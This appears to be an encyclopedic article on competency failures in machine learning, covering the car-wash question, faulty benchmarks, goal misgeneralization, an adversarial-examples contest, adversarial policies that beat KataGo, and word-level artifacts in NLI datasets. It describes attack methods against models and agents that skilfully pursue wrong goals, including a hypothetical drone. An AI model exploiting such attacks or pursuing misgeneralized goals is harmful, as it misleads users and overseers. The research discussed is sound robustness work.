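# Competency problems in machine learning: failures on inputs that people find trivially easy

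## What counts as a competency failure

In machine learning, a competency failure is a wrong answer on an input that is clearly part of a system's task and that almost any capable person would get right. Such failures occur in image classifiers, in language models (systems that take in and produce text) and in models that handle both text and pictures, including systems that do well on much harder work. They can go unnoticed when a system's average score is high.

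A well-known example is a question that circulated online in early 2026. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. Wunderlich put the question to 53 language models for the software company Opper in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, requiring each to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Forty-two chose "walk", mostly with the explanation that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel. When Wunderlich repeated the question ten times per model, five models were right every time, 15 were right some of the time, and 33 were never right. One of the 33, Claude Sonnet 4.5, mentioned in its reasoning that an automatic wash might need the car to be driven in, but still answered "walk".

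Stronger models have since replaced most of those 53, but such failures persist. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) showed late-2026 models a picture of coffee mugs and asked how many of the front mugs had no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several companies got it wrong.

### A working definition

The phrase "competency failure" has no settled definition. Researchers describe overlapping sets of cases as failures of reliability, robustness or common sense. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) uses the similar phrase "competency problem" in a narrower technical sense, for a task in which no single feature of the input, such as one word, carries information about the correct answer.

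A usable definition of a competency failure has three parts. First, the input has to belong to the task as people understand it. A photograph of a cow on a beach qualifies for a program that names animals, even if its developers only collected photographs of cows in fields. Second, capable people have to agree on the answer with little effort. Third, somebody has to be offering the model as able to do the task. Being unable to answer the car-wash question is therefore a competency failure for a general assistant sold for everyday advice, but not for a chess program.

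Human agreement is the part of the definition that most needs checking. Wunderlich arranged for 10,000 people to answer the same forced choice, and only 71.5% chose "drive", far fewer than Wunderlich had expected. Some of the shortfall may be due to inattention, since the respondents had two buttons and little reason to stop and think. Still, the most famous recent example meets the definition less clearly than it first appears to.

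Researchers differ on how much human agreement they require before counting an input as easy. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, counted only pictures on which every human judge agreed. Kelly and colleagues had four people attempt each candidate question independently and kept the questions that at least three of them solved. Of 315 questions that the researchers had written to be easy, 64 failed this test, so an author's belief that a question is trivial is weak evidence. A strict threshold discards some easy questions because one judge slipped, but a loose one admits questions on which people often make the same mistake as the model.

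### Average error and the mix of inputs

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Developers run the model on a set of examples, the training data, and adjust the parameters until its outputs mostly match the right answers. They then measure its performance on test data, which are examples they kept out of training. The training and test data usually come from the same source, so they have much the same mix of common and rare cases. A probability distribution describes this mix by giving the probability of each kind of input.

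Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of inputs in training or testing and the mix that the model meets in use. It occurs, for example, when a classifier trained on daytime photographs is used in a night-time camera. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard account of why this causes trouble. Two settings of the parameters can do equally well on the training data but produce different outputs on other kinds of input. Which one training produces depends partly on the learning method's built-in tendencies and partly on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values.

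The average error of a model *f* under a distribution *P* is the probability that it answers wrongly when an input *x* comes from *P*:

err(*f*, *P*) = Pr[*f*(*x*) ≠ *y*(*x*)], with *x* distributed according to *P*

Here *y*(*x*) is the right answer. This is the model's expected error, the average over *P* when each wrong answer counts as 1 and each right answer as 0. Now let *H* be the set of in-scope inputs on which capable people readily agree. The competency failures of *f* are the wrong answers inside *H*, that is, the cases where *x* is in *H* and *f*(*x*) ≠ *y*(*x*). (Many language models can answer the same question differently on different attempts, and for them each input has a probability of failure.)

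Average error depends on *P*, but the definition of a competency failure does not. A low average error guarantees that competency failures are rare under *P*, but they could still be common under a different mix of inputs.

Suppose that a model is perfect on 99% of test inputs. The remaining 1% come from one rare setting, and there it is right half the time. Its score is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995, or 99.5%.

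The model is then deployed where the rare setting makes up 40% of inputs. Its error rate is now 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20, or 20%, up from 0.5%. The model is the same, and its error rate has risen fortyfold because the rare setting is forty times as common.

A second model could score the same 99.5% by making errors at random on one input in 200, whatever the setting, and its error rate would still be 0.5% after the shift. The test score doesn't distinguish the two models. *Not a Number*, by Burnell, Burden and colleagues, illustrates this with two self-driving cars that complete equal shares of their trips. One is almost perfect in good visibility but struggles on winding roads in heavy fog, while the other copes with any weather but occasionally crashes for no apparent reason. An operator who knows about the first car's weakness can keep it off the road in heavy fog, but has no comparable way to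 prevent the second car's crashes.

Changing the mix can also inflate a model's score. Burnell and colleagues imagine an agent, a program that acts in an environment, which reaches its target in 50 of 100 navigation trials. Its testers then add 1,000 trials in which the target is directly in front of it. If the agent passes all of those, its success rate rises to about 95%, even though it navigates no better than before.

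Because competency failures can produce so few errors, they are easy to overlook, particularly if the test itself has faults. In the worked example, a test of 1,000 inputs would include the rare setting about ten times, and the model would give about five wrong answers.

### Hard, faulty and out-of-scope inputs

Many tests do have such faults. Developers tend to retire a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, when models reach 90% to 95% on it, because they assume the remaining errors reflect bad questions or wrong answer keys. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked that assumption on fifteen older benchmarks. They gave the questions to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that any model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions, such as an arithmetic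 problem that begins with ten cattle stalls and ends with twenty.

The assumption was about half right. On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions accounted for more than half of the apparent model failures. In GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems, about 5% of the questions were faulty. At that rate, a test of 1,000 questions would contain 50 faulty ones, compared with the five real failures in the worked example. But some failures were real. In one question, a person stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea because "it" got full of ink, and the models had to identify what "it" was. Most models of early 2025 failed to pick the coffee. The count of faulty questions is a minimum, since the method misses any faulty question on which all the models agree with the answer key.

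Results in image classification are similar. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a strong classifier had made on part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A panel of five decided that 298 (44%) were not clear mistakes, because the model was right, the picture was unclear, or the original label was wrong. The panel rated about 41% of the remaining 378 as major, meaning that a person who understood the categories would find the answer obviously wrong. In one, the model classified a picture of dough as a jigsaw puzzle. The rest were minor, such as confusing the kuvasz with the Great Pyrenees, a similar breed of dog.

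Only the major mistakes are candidates for competency failures. There are roughly 154 of these images, less than a quarter of the original 676. Counting every apparent error would greatly overstate the problem, but attributing them all to bad labels would miss it. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that the panel's ratings involve judgement, and another panel would probably have disagreed about whether some of the mistakes were major.

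Some inputs fall outside the task. In about 14% of the 378 mistakes, the picture contained something that resembled an ImageNet category but had no category of its own. For instance, the classifier called a chinchilla a hamster, but "chinchilla" was not on its list of labels. A person would say "none of these", but a model that must choose from a fixed list has no right answer available, so the error is partly the fault of the people who framed the task. If the developers add an option to decline, the same picture falls within the task, and it is fair to count a confident "hamster" as a failure of the model.

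### Capable systems with the wrong goal

A system can also do badly because it is skilfully doing something other than what its developers wanted. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used rewards to train agents to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but they ran to the right-hand end and often missed the coin. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization and contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

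One of the systems that Shah and colleagues describe failed in both ways. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and it had learned to do so by following a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that always chose the wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully and kept incurring penalties, although it could observe each one. It scored well below zero, whereas an agent that does nothing or moves at random would usually score zero or one.

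The distinction affects the choice of remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a learned world model. Improving that model should make the agent more competent in new surroundings. But if the agent misjudges what is worth achieving, a better model lets it pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

Competency failures can be hard to distinguish from wrong goals in practice. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples of arithmetic with exactly two unknowns, in which the model asked the user for each value and then computed the result. They then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns. Gopher asked what 6 was, received the reply "6", and answered 8. The exchange is consistent with two readings. It could be a competency failure, because a schoolchild would have answered at once. Shah and colleagues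 interpret it as a wrong goal, because the model had learned to ask at least one question before answering and its arithmetic was intact.

Their provisional test of capability is whether people can quickly get the model to do the task well with a little extra training or better instructions in the prompt. By that test, at least one of the models that failed the car-wash question was capable of answering it. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version of the question twenty times and got no right answers. When the prompt told the model to set out the situation, task, action and result before concluding, it was right 85% of the time. When the prompt instead gave facts about the car and where it was parked, the model was right 30% of the time.

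Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, which tested twelve models on 1,145 questions, each with a practical impossibility hidden among distracting numbers. The researchers had selected the questions for causing failures, and the best model avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. When asked again without the distracting task, models often produced the missing common sense, and the researchers conclude that the failure is one of "elicitation, not competence". Their follow-up concentrated on cases where the model had noticed the problem but gone along with the request anyway, so it is less informative about models that never mentioned the problem.

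Almost any consistent mistake fits some goal if the observer may choose the goal afterwards. If the model had the ability to answer the car-wash question correctly but consistently answered "walk", its behaviour would fit a goal such as finding the most economical way to cover 50 metres. That seems too weak a reason to count the failure as a case of wrong goals. Langosco and colleagues also require the system's actions to be more probable if it is pursuing some reward than if it is following an unoptimised rule. An agent that steers past obstacles for a whole level provides evidence of that kind, but a one-word answer provides hardly any. Langosco and colleagues accept that the two kinds of failure are difficult to separate in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples labelled with right answers.

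A model can also make the same mistake consistently without pursuing a wrong objective, just as a thermometer can always read two degrees high without having any objective. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits a model's error into bias, the tendency to make one particular mistake, and variance, the tendency to be wrong in different ways on different attempts, and associates bias with pursuit of a wrong objective. On the car-wash question, the 33 models that were never right show bias and the 15 that wavered show variance.

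Others would count many more of these failures as problems with goals rather than competence. The Thing of Things blog post *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* describes a hypothetical military drone that shoots a child because all the soldiers in its training data wore hats and the child was wearing one. According to the post, the drone can see and aim well but has learned the wrong goal. The post explains chatbots' invented facts in the same way, as the result of training that rewards guessing over admitting ignorance. A reader objected that if every departure from ideal behaviour is misalignment, the word no longer identifies a special kind of risk. The objection is fair, because "hat means soldier" is a shortcut, a rule that happened to give the right label in the training data, and a simple classifier with no goals could learn it too.

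Under the working definition, a wrong answer on an easy, in-scope input is a competency failure whether the model lacked the ability or had it and did not show it. Linguists draw the same distinction between competence and performance. The definition excludes cases where the system shows sustained skill in achieving a different goal, so it excludes the coin-collecting agents but includes the car-wash answers. Gopher's question about the number 6 is a borderline case.

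## A contest that allowed no confident mistakes on clear pictures

In 2018, Brown and colleagues proposed a contest that would test directly for competency failures. Defenders would submit programs that decide whether a picture shows a bird or a bicycle, and attackers would look for clear pictures that a program confidently mislabelled. One such picture would defeat a program, however low its average error.

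The proposal grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. In the usual experiment, an attacker takes a photograph that a classifier gets right and changes its pixels by amounts too small for people to notice. The classifier then often gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Keeping the changes tiny is convenient for researchers because the altered picture still shows what the original did, so nobody has to label it again. Brown and colleagues dropped this restriction and let attackers submit any picture. Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* explains that this was possible because people would label every submission.

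### What counted as a clear picture

At least three judges were to say whether each picture contained a bird and whether it contained a bicycle. A judge who answered "definitely yes" was also confident that no other judge would guess "no". The picture counted only if every judge answered "definitely yes" for one object and "definitely no" for the other. The bird or bicycle also had to be real and fully visible, and to fill at least half of the picture.

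These conditions exclude many pictures that people find easy, such as a robin partly hidden by a twig. The remaining pictures cover only a small part of bird recognition, but people are unlikely to disagree about what they show. Brown and colleagues chose birds and bicycles partly because machine-learning programs could already score perfectly on ordinary test pictures of them. Contestants therefore didn't need to raise the average score and could concentrate on the unusual pictures where programs still failed.

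Requiring judges to be unanimous excludes some clear pictures and still admits some doubtful ones. If three judges each carelessly reject 5% of clear pictures, and do so independently, the panel rejects about 14% of them (1 − 0.95³). This hinders an attacker little, since a similar picture will probably pass. Doubtful pictures are a bigger problem. If each judge has a 50% chance of deciding that a doubtful picture is definitely a bird, again independently, all three will agree on it one time in eight. An attacker who submitted the daily maximum of ten such pictures would get about one accepted each day. The rules let defenders appeal against such pictures to a review board, which could consult more judges.

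### One mistake, and the option to abstain

A program could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", where abstention means declining to answer instead of risking an error. Let *U* be the set of clear pictures and *y*(*x*) the label that the judges give to picture *x*. An attacker breaks the program *f* by finding

any *x* in *U* for which *f*(*x*) ≠ *y*(*x*) and *f*(*x*) ≠ "abstain".

The contest judged a program by the input on which it did worst, so a mistake counted in full however rare the picture was. If a program mislabels one clear picture in ten million, a test on 10,000 random pictures will miss the flaw 99.9% of the time. But the rules gave attackers the program's code and parameters, which they could use to construct pictures likely to fool it.

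A program could avoid all mistakes by always abstaining, so the organisers required each one to label at least 80% of a private collection of clean pictures correctly and to abstain on the rest. The share of inputs that a program answers is called its coverage.

The coverage requirement applied only to that collection, and a program could abstain on everything an attacker submitted. A defender could therefore try to win without being good at the task, using a program that recognised the style of the clean photographs and abstained on anything that looked different. Such a program might withstand every attack and still be unable to name a bird photographed from an odd angle, which a person would do at once. The organisers kept the collection private and reserved the right to run extra tests, but they aimed to prevent confident mistakes, which is a weaker requirement than matching people on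 easy pictures.

Half of the prize money was for the first program to survive 90 days after the organisers offered a reward for breaking it, and the other half was for attackers. A program's survival would have shown that motivated people with full access had failed to find a mistake, but it would not have proved that there was none.

### Why tiny pixel edits are too narrow a test

An image classifier that resists tiny pixel changes can still fail when someone alters the picture in another way, such as by rotating it. Brown and colleagues make this point and cite earlier work in which small rotations and shifts fooled classifiers. An attacker can also try one unaltered photograph after another until the classifier gets one wrong.

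They also estimated what share of all possible pictures the usual test covers. A picture of 229 by 229 pixels has 52,441 pixels, each with one of 256 values. If an attacker may move each pixel by up to 16 steps in either direction, about 32 values are available, or one in eight, so the pictures within reach of a given photograph make up about (1/8)^52,441 of the total. Counting the neighbours of all 40,152 photographs in a standard test set hardly changes this. The tiny share makes the argument look stronger than it is, because almost all possible pictures are noise that nobody would call a bird. The rotated photographs are better evidence, since people can still see what they show.

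### The warm-up

Before opening the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up that tested programs against three fixed attacks. One tried many combinations of shifts and rotations and kept those that fooled the program. The other two, SPSA and the boundary attack, changed pixels. SPSA made small trial changes and used their effect on the program's output to estimate which further changes would lead to an error. The boundary attack moved along the border where the program's answer switched from one label to the other.

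The contest's project page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, lists the following accuracies at 80% coverage, meaning a program could leave a fifth of the pictures unanswered.

| Program | Unaltered pictures | Shifts and rotations | SPSA | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network without a defence (September 2018) | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADESv2 (January 2019) | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
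| LLR_ADV_TRAIN (December 2019) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The undefended network was perfect on unaltered pictures and almost always wrong on pictures altered by SPSA. Within 15 months, Qin and Uesato submitted an entry with a perfect score against every attack. As its label indicates, the entry used adversarial training, in which developers generate inputs that fool a model, add them to the training data with the right answers, and train the model further.

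A perfect score against fixed attacks is weak evidence of robustness, as the organisers had warned. Brown and colleagues showed that a few lines of code could stop both pixel attacks without making a classifier better at recognising birds. The code added random noise to each picture and rounded the program's output to 0 or 1. The noise kept moving the border that the boundary attack follows, and the rounding hid the small differences in output that SPSA relies on. There is no indication that Qin and Uesato's entry used such tricks, but only attackers who could adapt to it would have shown how robust it was.

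In April 2020, the organisers were checking the entry and preparing to launch the full contest. The project's code last changed in September 2020, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Neither the project page nor the index records a launch, a broken defence or a prize. The contest may have gone ahead elsewhere, but it has no documented result.

The warm-up scores are also too old to show how well a classifier built in 2025 or 2026 would resist unrestricted changes. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) still listed image classifiers among the systems that fail badly on adversarial inputs, citing studies from 2021 and 2023. The late-2026 models that miscounted steaming coffee mugs show that a strong model can fail on a clear, unaltered picture, but counting mugs is harder than telling a bird from a bicycle.

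### Go programs and the ring attack

The board game Go offers better evidence of what happens when attackers can adapt. An attacker can make any legal move, and the rules determine who wins, so no judges are needed. Players capture a group of stones by surrounding it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. By playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, the program learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which it then captured. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

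The attacking program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 visits per move, a measure of how much a program looks ahead. At this setting, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Even at ten million visits, the attacker won 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker was a poor player that lost to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

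Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first was adversarial training by KataGo's developer, who had started a small share of the program's practice games from ring positions. The second was a longer version of the same idea, with nine rounds in which the researchers alternately trained an attacker and a defender. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. KataGo's developer had suggested that the original type judged whether a group was safe from local patterns and that this failed for large groups. All three defences lost to newly trained attackers:

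| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023) | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023) | New ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023) | "Gift" attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from ring positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
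| Nine rounds of training | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | New ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language account of the same research. The defences made attacks harder, and searching further ahead also helped, giving almost complete protection in one case. But they worked much better against attacks the defender had already encountered than against new variants, even though people see little difference between the variants and can handle all of them easily. Since the type of network has been ruled out as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect the training process, in which a program plays only against itself and may never need to learn how vulnerable a large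 ring is.

In July 2026 the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, Shin won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory. That is ordinary good play and has little to do with these experiments. A month later Ke Jie, who had played against the program AlphaGo, described something closer to the ring attack. In 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), another Chinese report, Ke claims that people can beat the best Go programs by pretending to be hopeless at the game, even when the program starts with nine extra stones. He gave no win rates. The attacks by Wang and colleagues and by Tseng and colleagues predate the stronger network announced on KataGo's training site in April 2026.

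## Text classifiers that answered from single words

Most text classifiers of the 2010s learned from examples that people had written and labelled, unlike Go programs such as KataGo, which learn by playing against themselves. The writers' habits often made a label predictable from a single word. A classifier could score well by relying on such words, then fail on a sentence in which the word didn't indicate the usual label.

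The best-documented case is natural language inference, in which a classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The right answer is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either.

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a dataset of 570,152 sentence pairs for this task. About 2,500 online workers wrote the hypotheses. A worker saw the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as definitely true, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as something that might be true, and "The pets are sitting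 on a couch" as definitely false.

Four more workers then labelled about a tenth of the pairs. At least three of the five people agreed on 98% of these, but all five agreed on only 58%. Most of SNLI is therefore easy if only a majority must agree, but requiring unanimity, as the bird-or-bicycle contest did, would exclude about two-fifths of it.

### Guessing the label without the premise

The label should be hard to predict from the hypothesis alone, because the same sentence can be true of one photograph and false of another. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the hypotheses. It labelled 67% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, the classifier scored between 52% and 54%.

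*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) used ten datasets to test classifiers that were given only the hypothesis. On six of them, the classifiers did better than always guessing the most common label. The gain was largest on SNLI, where the classifier scored 69%.

Some words almost determine the correct label. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) found that 2,368 of the 2,381 SNLI training pairs containing "nobody" were contradictions. This is probably because denying the caption is a quick way to write something false. Gururangan and colleagues reproduce an example in which a worker was given a caption about an older man in a red cap painting the Golden Gate Bridge and wrote "Nobody wears a cap".

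Other clues have similar origins. "Sleeping" suggests a contradiction because most of the photographs show people doing something, and "cat" does because many show dogs. "Outdoors" and "animal" suggest entailment, and both ideas appear in the example given to the workers. Neutral hypotheses tend to be longer and often add a purpose or a detail such as "tall" or "sad". These clues are artifacts, which are links between a simple feature and a label that come from how people collected the data.

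"Nobody" occurs in only about 0.4% of the training pairs, so most of the 67% must come from other clues. Some correct guesses made without the premise reflect knowledge about the world rather than a flaw. In one of the datasets that Poliak and colleagues tested, the classifier learned that "Experts were sentient" is probably true and "The campaign was sentient" is probably false. Such guesses are still weak evidence that the classifier can compare two sentences.

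A rule such as "nobody means contradiction" can cause a competency failure. Given the premise "The street is deserted" and the hypothesis "There is nobody in the street", almost anyone would answer "entailment", but a classifier using the rule would answer "contradiction". SNLI's own test pairs would hardly reveal the problem, because the same workers wrote both the training and test pairs, and the rule gives the right answer for nearly every test pair with "nobody" in the hypothesis.

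Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into those that their hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). Three leading classifiers of the time that also saw the premise were right on 92% to 93% of the easy pairs but only 69% to 73% of the hard ones. The researchers concluded that earlier scores had overstated the classifiers' ability. Wrong or disputed labels may explain some of the gap, since pairs with such labels are also more likely to end up in the hard group.

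### A task in which no single word helps

Which of these links should count as flaws? Gardner and colleagues gave a strict answer: in a task that requires understanding language, all of them. Their definition of a competency problem formalises this. Let *x*ᵢ stand for the presence of a particular word and *y* for the label. A task is a competency problem if

*p*(*y* | *x*ᵢ) is uniform over the labels, for every single feature *x*ᵢ.

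With two labels, each must have probability 1/2 whichever word one looks at, and with SNLI's three labels the figure is 1/3.

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a four-phrase dataset that satisfies the definition. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word helps predict the label, and a reader has to combine the two words in a phrase to get the answer.

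Gardner and colleagues also apply the definition to film reviews. A review containing "amazing" is more likely than not to be favourable, and a company that only wants to sort reviews should use that fact. But the link reflects how often reviewers use the word in praise. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can follow a negation or be sarcastic, and wouldn't decide from that word alone. The researchers argue that if a dataset is meant to test whether a machine understands how people express opinions, the machine should not be able to succeed by counting words.

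### How biased collection produces artifacts

Human writers are unlikely to produce such a dataset. Gardner and colleagues modelled how bias enters as a process of rejection. Their model starts with an unbiased pool in which a share *f* of the examples contain "amazing", half of them positive and half negative. A collector draws an example at random. If it contains "amazing" and is negative, the collector rejects it with probability *r* and draws again. The collector keeps every example it doesn't reject.

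Let *a* be the probability that the example the collector ends up with contains the word and is positive. There are two ways for this to happen. The first draw may be such an example, which has probability *f*/2. Or the collector may reject the first draw, which has probability *fr*/2, and then the process starts afresh with the same chance *a* of ending that way:

*a* = *f*/2 + (*fr*/2)*a*, so *a* = *f*/(2 − *fr*)

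Let *b* be the probability that the final example contains the word, whatever its label. This adds the case where the first draw is negative but the collector keeps it:

*b* = *f*/2 + *f*(1 − *r*)/2 + (*fr*/2)*b*, so *b* = *f*(2 − *r*)/(2 − *fr*)

The probability that an example is positive, given that it contains the word, is the first quantity divided by the second:

*p*(*y* | *x*ᵢ) = *a*/*b* = 1/(2 − *r*)

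The word's overall frequency *f* cancels out. With no rejection, the probability is 1/2. If *r* = 0.2, the collector keeps 80 negative examples for every 100 positive ones, and the probability is 100/180, or about 0.556. As *r* approaches 1, the word approaches guaranteeing a positive label, much as "nobody" nearly guarantees a contradiction.

People do not write captions by drawing from an unbiased pool, and Gardner and colleagues offer the model only as an approximation of the result of human bias. It shows why collecting more data in the same way does not remove that bias. In a sample with *n* occurrences of the word, the observed share of positive labels has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* = 1/(2 − *r*). (The formula printed in the paper has an extra square, apparently by mistake.) As *n* grows, the observed share converges to 0.556 rather than 0.5.

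### Testing a dataset for artifacts

The model leads to a simple statistical test. If the true share is *p*₀ and the observed share is *p̂*, then

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

measures how far the observation lies from an unbiased result, in units of the variation to expect from chance. With two labels, *p*₀ is 1/2.

Testing thousands of words will produce some large values of *z* by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divided their permitted error rate of 1% by the 28,000 words in SNLI's vocabulary, which puts the threshold at about *z* = 4.96. The results below are for a word with *r* = 0.2, assuming that the observed share equals the expected 0.556.

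| Occurrences of the word | *z* | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | No |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | No |
| 2,000 | 5.0 | Just |
| 10,000 | 11.1 | Yes |

The word is equally biased in every row, and only the strength of the evidence changes. This is why larger datasets have more detectable artifacts. For "nobody" in SNLI, where *p*₀ is 1/3, the counts reported by Serrano and colleagues give a *z* of about 68.

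Earlier studies mostly ranked words by how strongly they were associated with a label. That method finds "nobody" but misses very common words that are only slightly associated with a label. The new test found many of these, including "for" and "to", which are associated with neutral, and "there" and "near", which are associated with entailment.

A word can have a high *z* even if its bias is small. If *r* is 0.01, the word's share of positive labels is 0.5025, which is useless for guessing labels, but the word would still cross the threshold after a little under a million occurrences. The test shows that a link between a word and a label is unlikely to be due to chance. Finding out whether models use the link requires a separate experiment.

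### Whether trained models use the clues

Gardner and colleagues ran such an experiment on two modest-sized language models that other researchers had trained, one on SNLI and the other on RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth as large. They gave each model a single word as the premise with no hypothesis, then the same word as the hypothesis with no premise, and averaged the two probabilities it assigned to each label. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* to the 50 with the lowest.

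In the SNLI model, the high-*z* words raised the probability of "contradiction" by 12.5 percentage points more than the low-*z* words did. The difference was 14.7 points for "entailment" and 7.9 for "neutral". In the RTE model, the difference for "entailment" was 2.2 points. The researchers attribute this smaller effect to RTE's smaller dataset, although the two models also differed in design. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and that a model may treat a word differently inside a sentence.

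Serrano and colleagues used ordinary test pairs instead. They took up to 50 words most strongly linked to each label and compared models' accuracy on pairs where such a word appeared with its usual label and pairs where it appeared with another. A model that ignored these clues should be about equally accurate on both groups. Models trained on SNLI were more accurate on pairs with the usual label, and the probability of a gap that large by chance was below one in 10¹⁶. The result was similar for a dataset of duplicate questions and weaker for a third dataset, which had the least bias.

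### Small edits that change the answer

Editing an example slightly so that the right answer changes can expose a model's reliance on clues. A contrast set is a group of test examples made this way, and a model does well on it only if its answers change when they should. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the phrase "with forks" describes the eating, but in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", the phrase "with meatballs" describes the spaghetti. A program that has learned to link "with" to the verb "ate" will get the second sentence wrong. Gardner and colleagues found that many of the verb-and-preposition pairs in an existing contrast set of this kind were statistical artifacts in the training data, or close to it, which could explain why models had done badly on the set.

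Contrast sets change an input so that the correct answer changes, while invariance tests change something that shouldn't affect the answer. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes both. A model that labels reviews by the word "pizza" might fail an invariance test that replaces "pizza" with "sushi", and a model that ignores "not" would fail on a contrast set that inserts it.

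Developers can also use edited examples for training, in which case researchers call them counterfactual data. The hope is that a model which sees both versions will learn what made the difference. Gardner and colleagues worked out when the editing removes artifacts. For a word that appears in an edited text, let *e* be the probability that the editor added it, and let *s* be the probability that the edit changed the label. If these quantities are independent of each other and of the words, the word gives no information about the label in the edited texts exactly when

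*r*(1 − *e*)(1 − 2*s*) = 0

The edited data is therefore unbiased in three cases. The first is if the original data was already unbiased (*r* = 0), which makes editing unnecessary. The second is if the editor added every word in the new text (*e* = 1), which is no longer a small edit. The third is if the edits change the label half the time (*s* = 1/2). Both labels are then equally likely after editing, whatever the old label was, so any link between the word and the old label does not carry over to the new label.

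Reversing the label with every edit does not remove the bias from the edited texts. If a word appears with a positive label 55.6% of the time in the original texts and the edits leave it in place, it appears with a positive label 44.4% of the time in the edited texts. The word still gives information about the label, but in the opposite direction. Training on the original and edited texts together could cancel the two biases, but the result above concerns the edited texts alone.

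Gardner and colleagues checked the prediction on two datasets that already had edited versions. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about paragraphs, the median word had an *s* of 0.43, and nearly all the detectable artifacts disappeared in the edited questions. In IMDb, a set of film reviews, the edits always changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many artifacts as the originals. Both results fit the theory, but two datasets are weak evidence, especially as short questions and long reviews differ in other ways. The researchers also consider the independence assumptions unrealistic for human editing. They recommend the half-the-time rule as a guideline to monitor during data collection.

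Even well-designed edits may not improve a model. Gardner and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Huang, Liu and Bowman, who found that models trained on SNLI data with counterfactual examples generalised no better than models trained on data without them.

### More writers, fewer examples or different weights

Another proposal is to use more annotators, the people who write or label the examples. If one person overuses "amazing" in praise and another overuses it in complaints, their biases partly cancel. This doesn't help if everyone has the same habit, which is more likely when they all follow the same instructions. SNLI had about 2,500 contributors, and all of them saw the example about the dogs.

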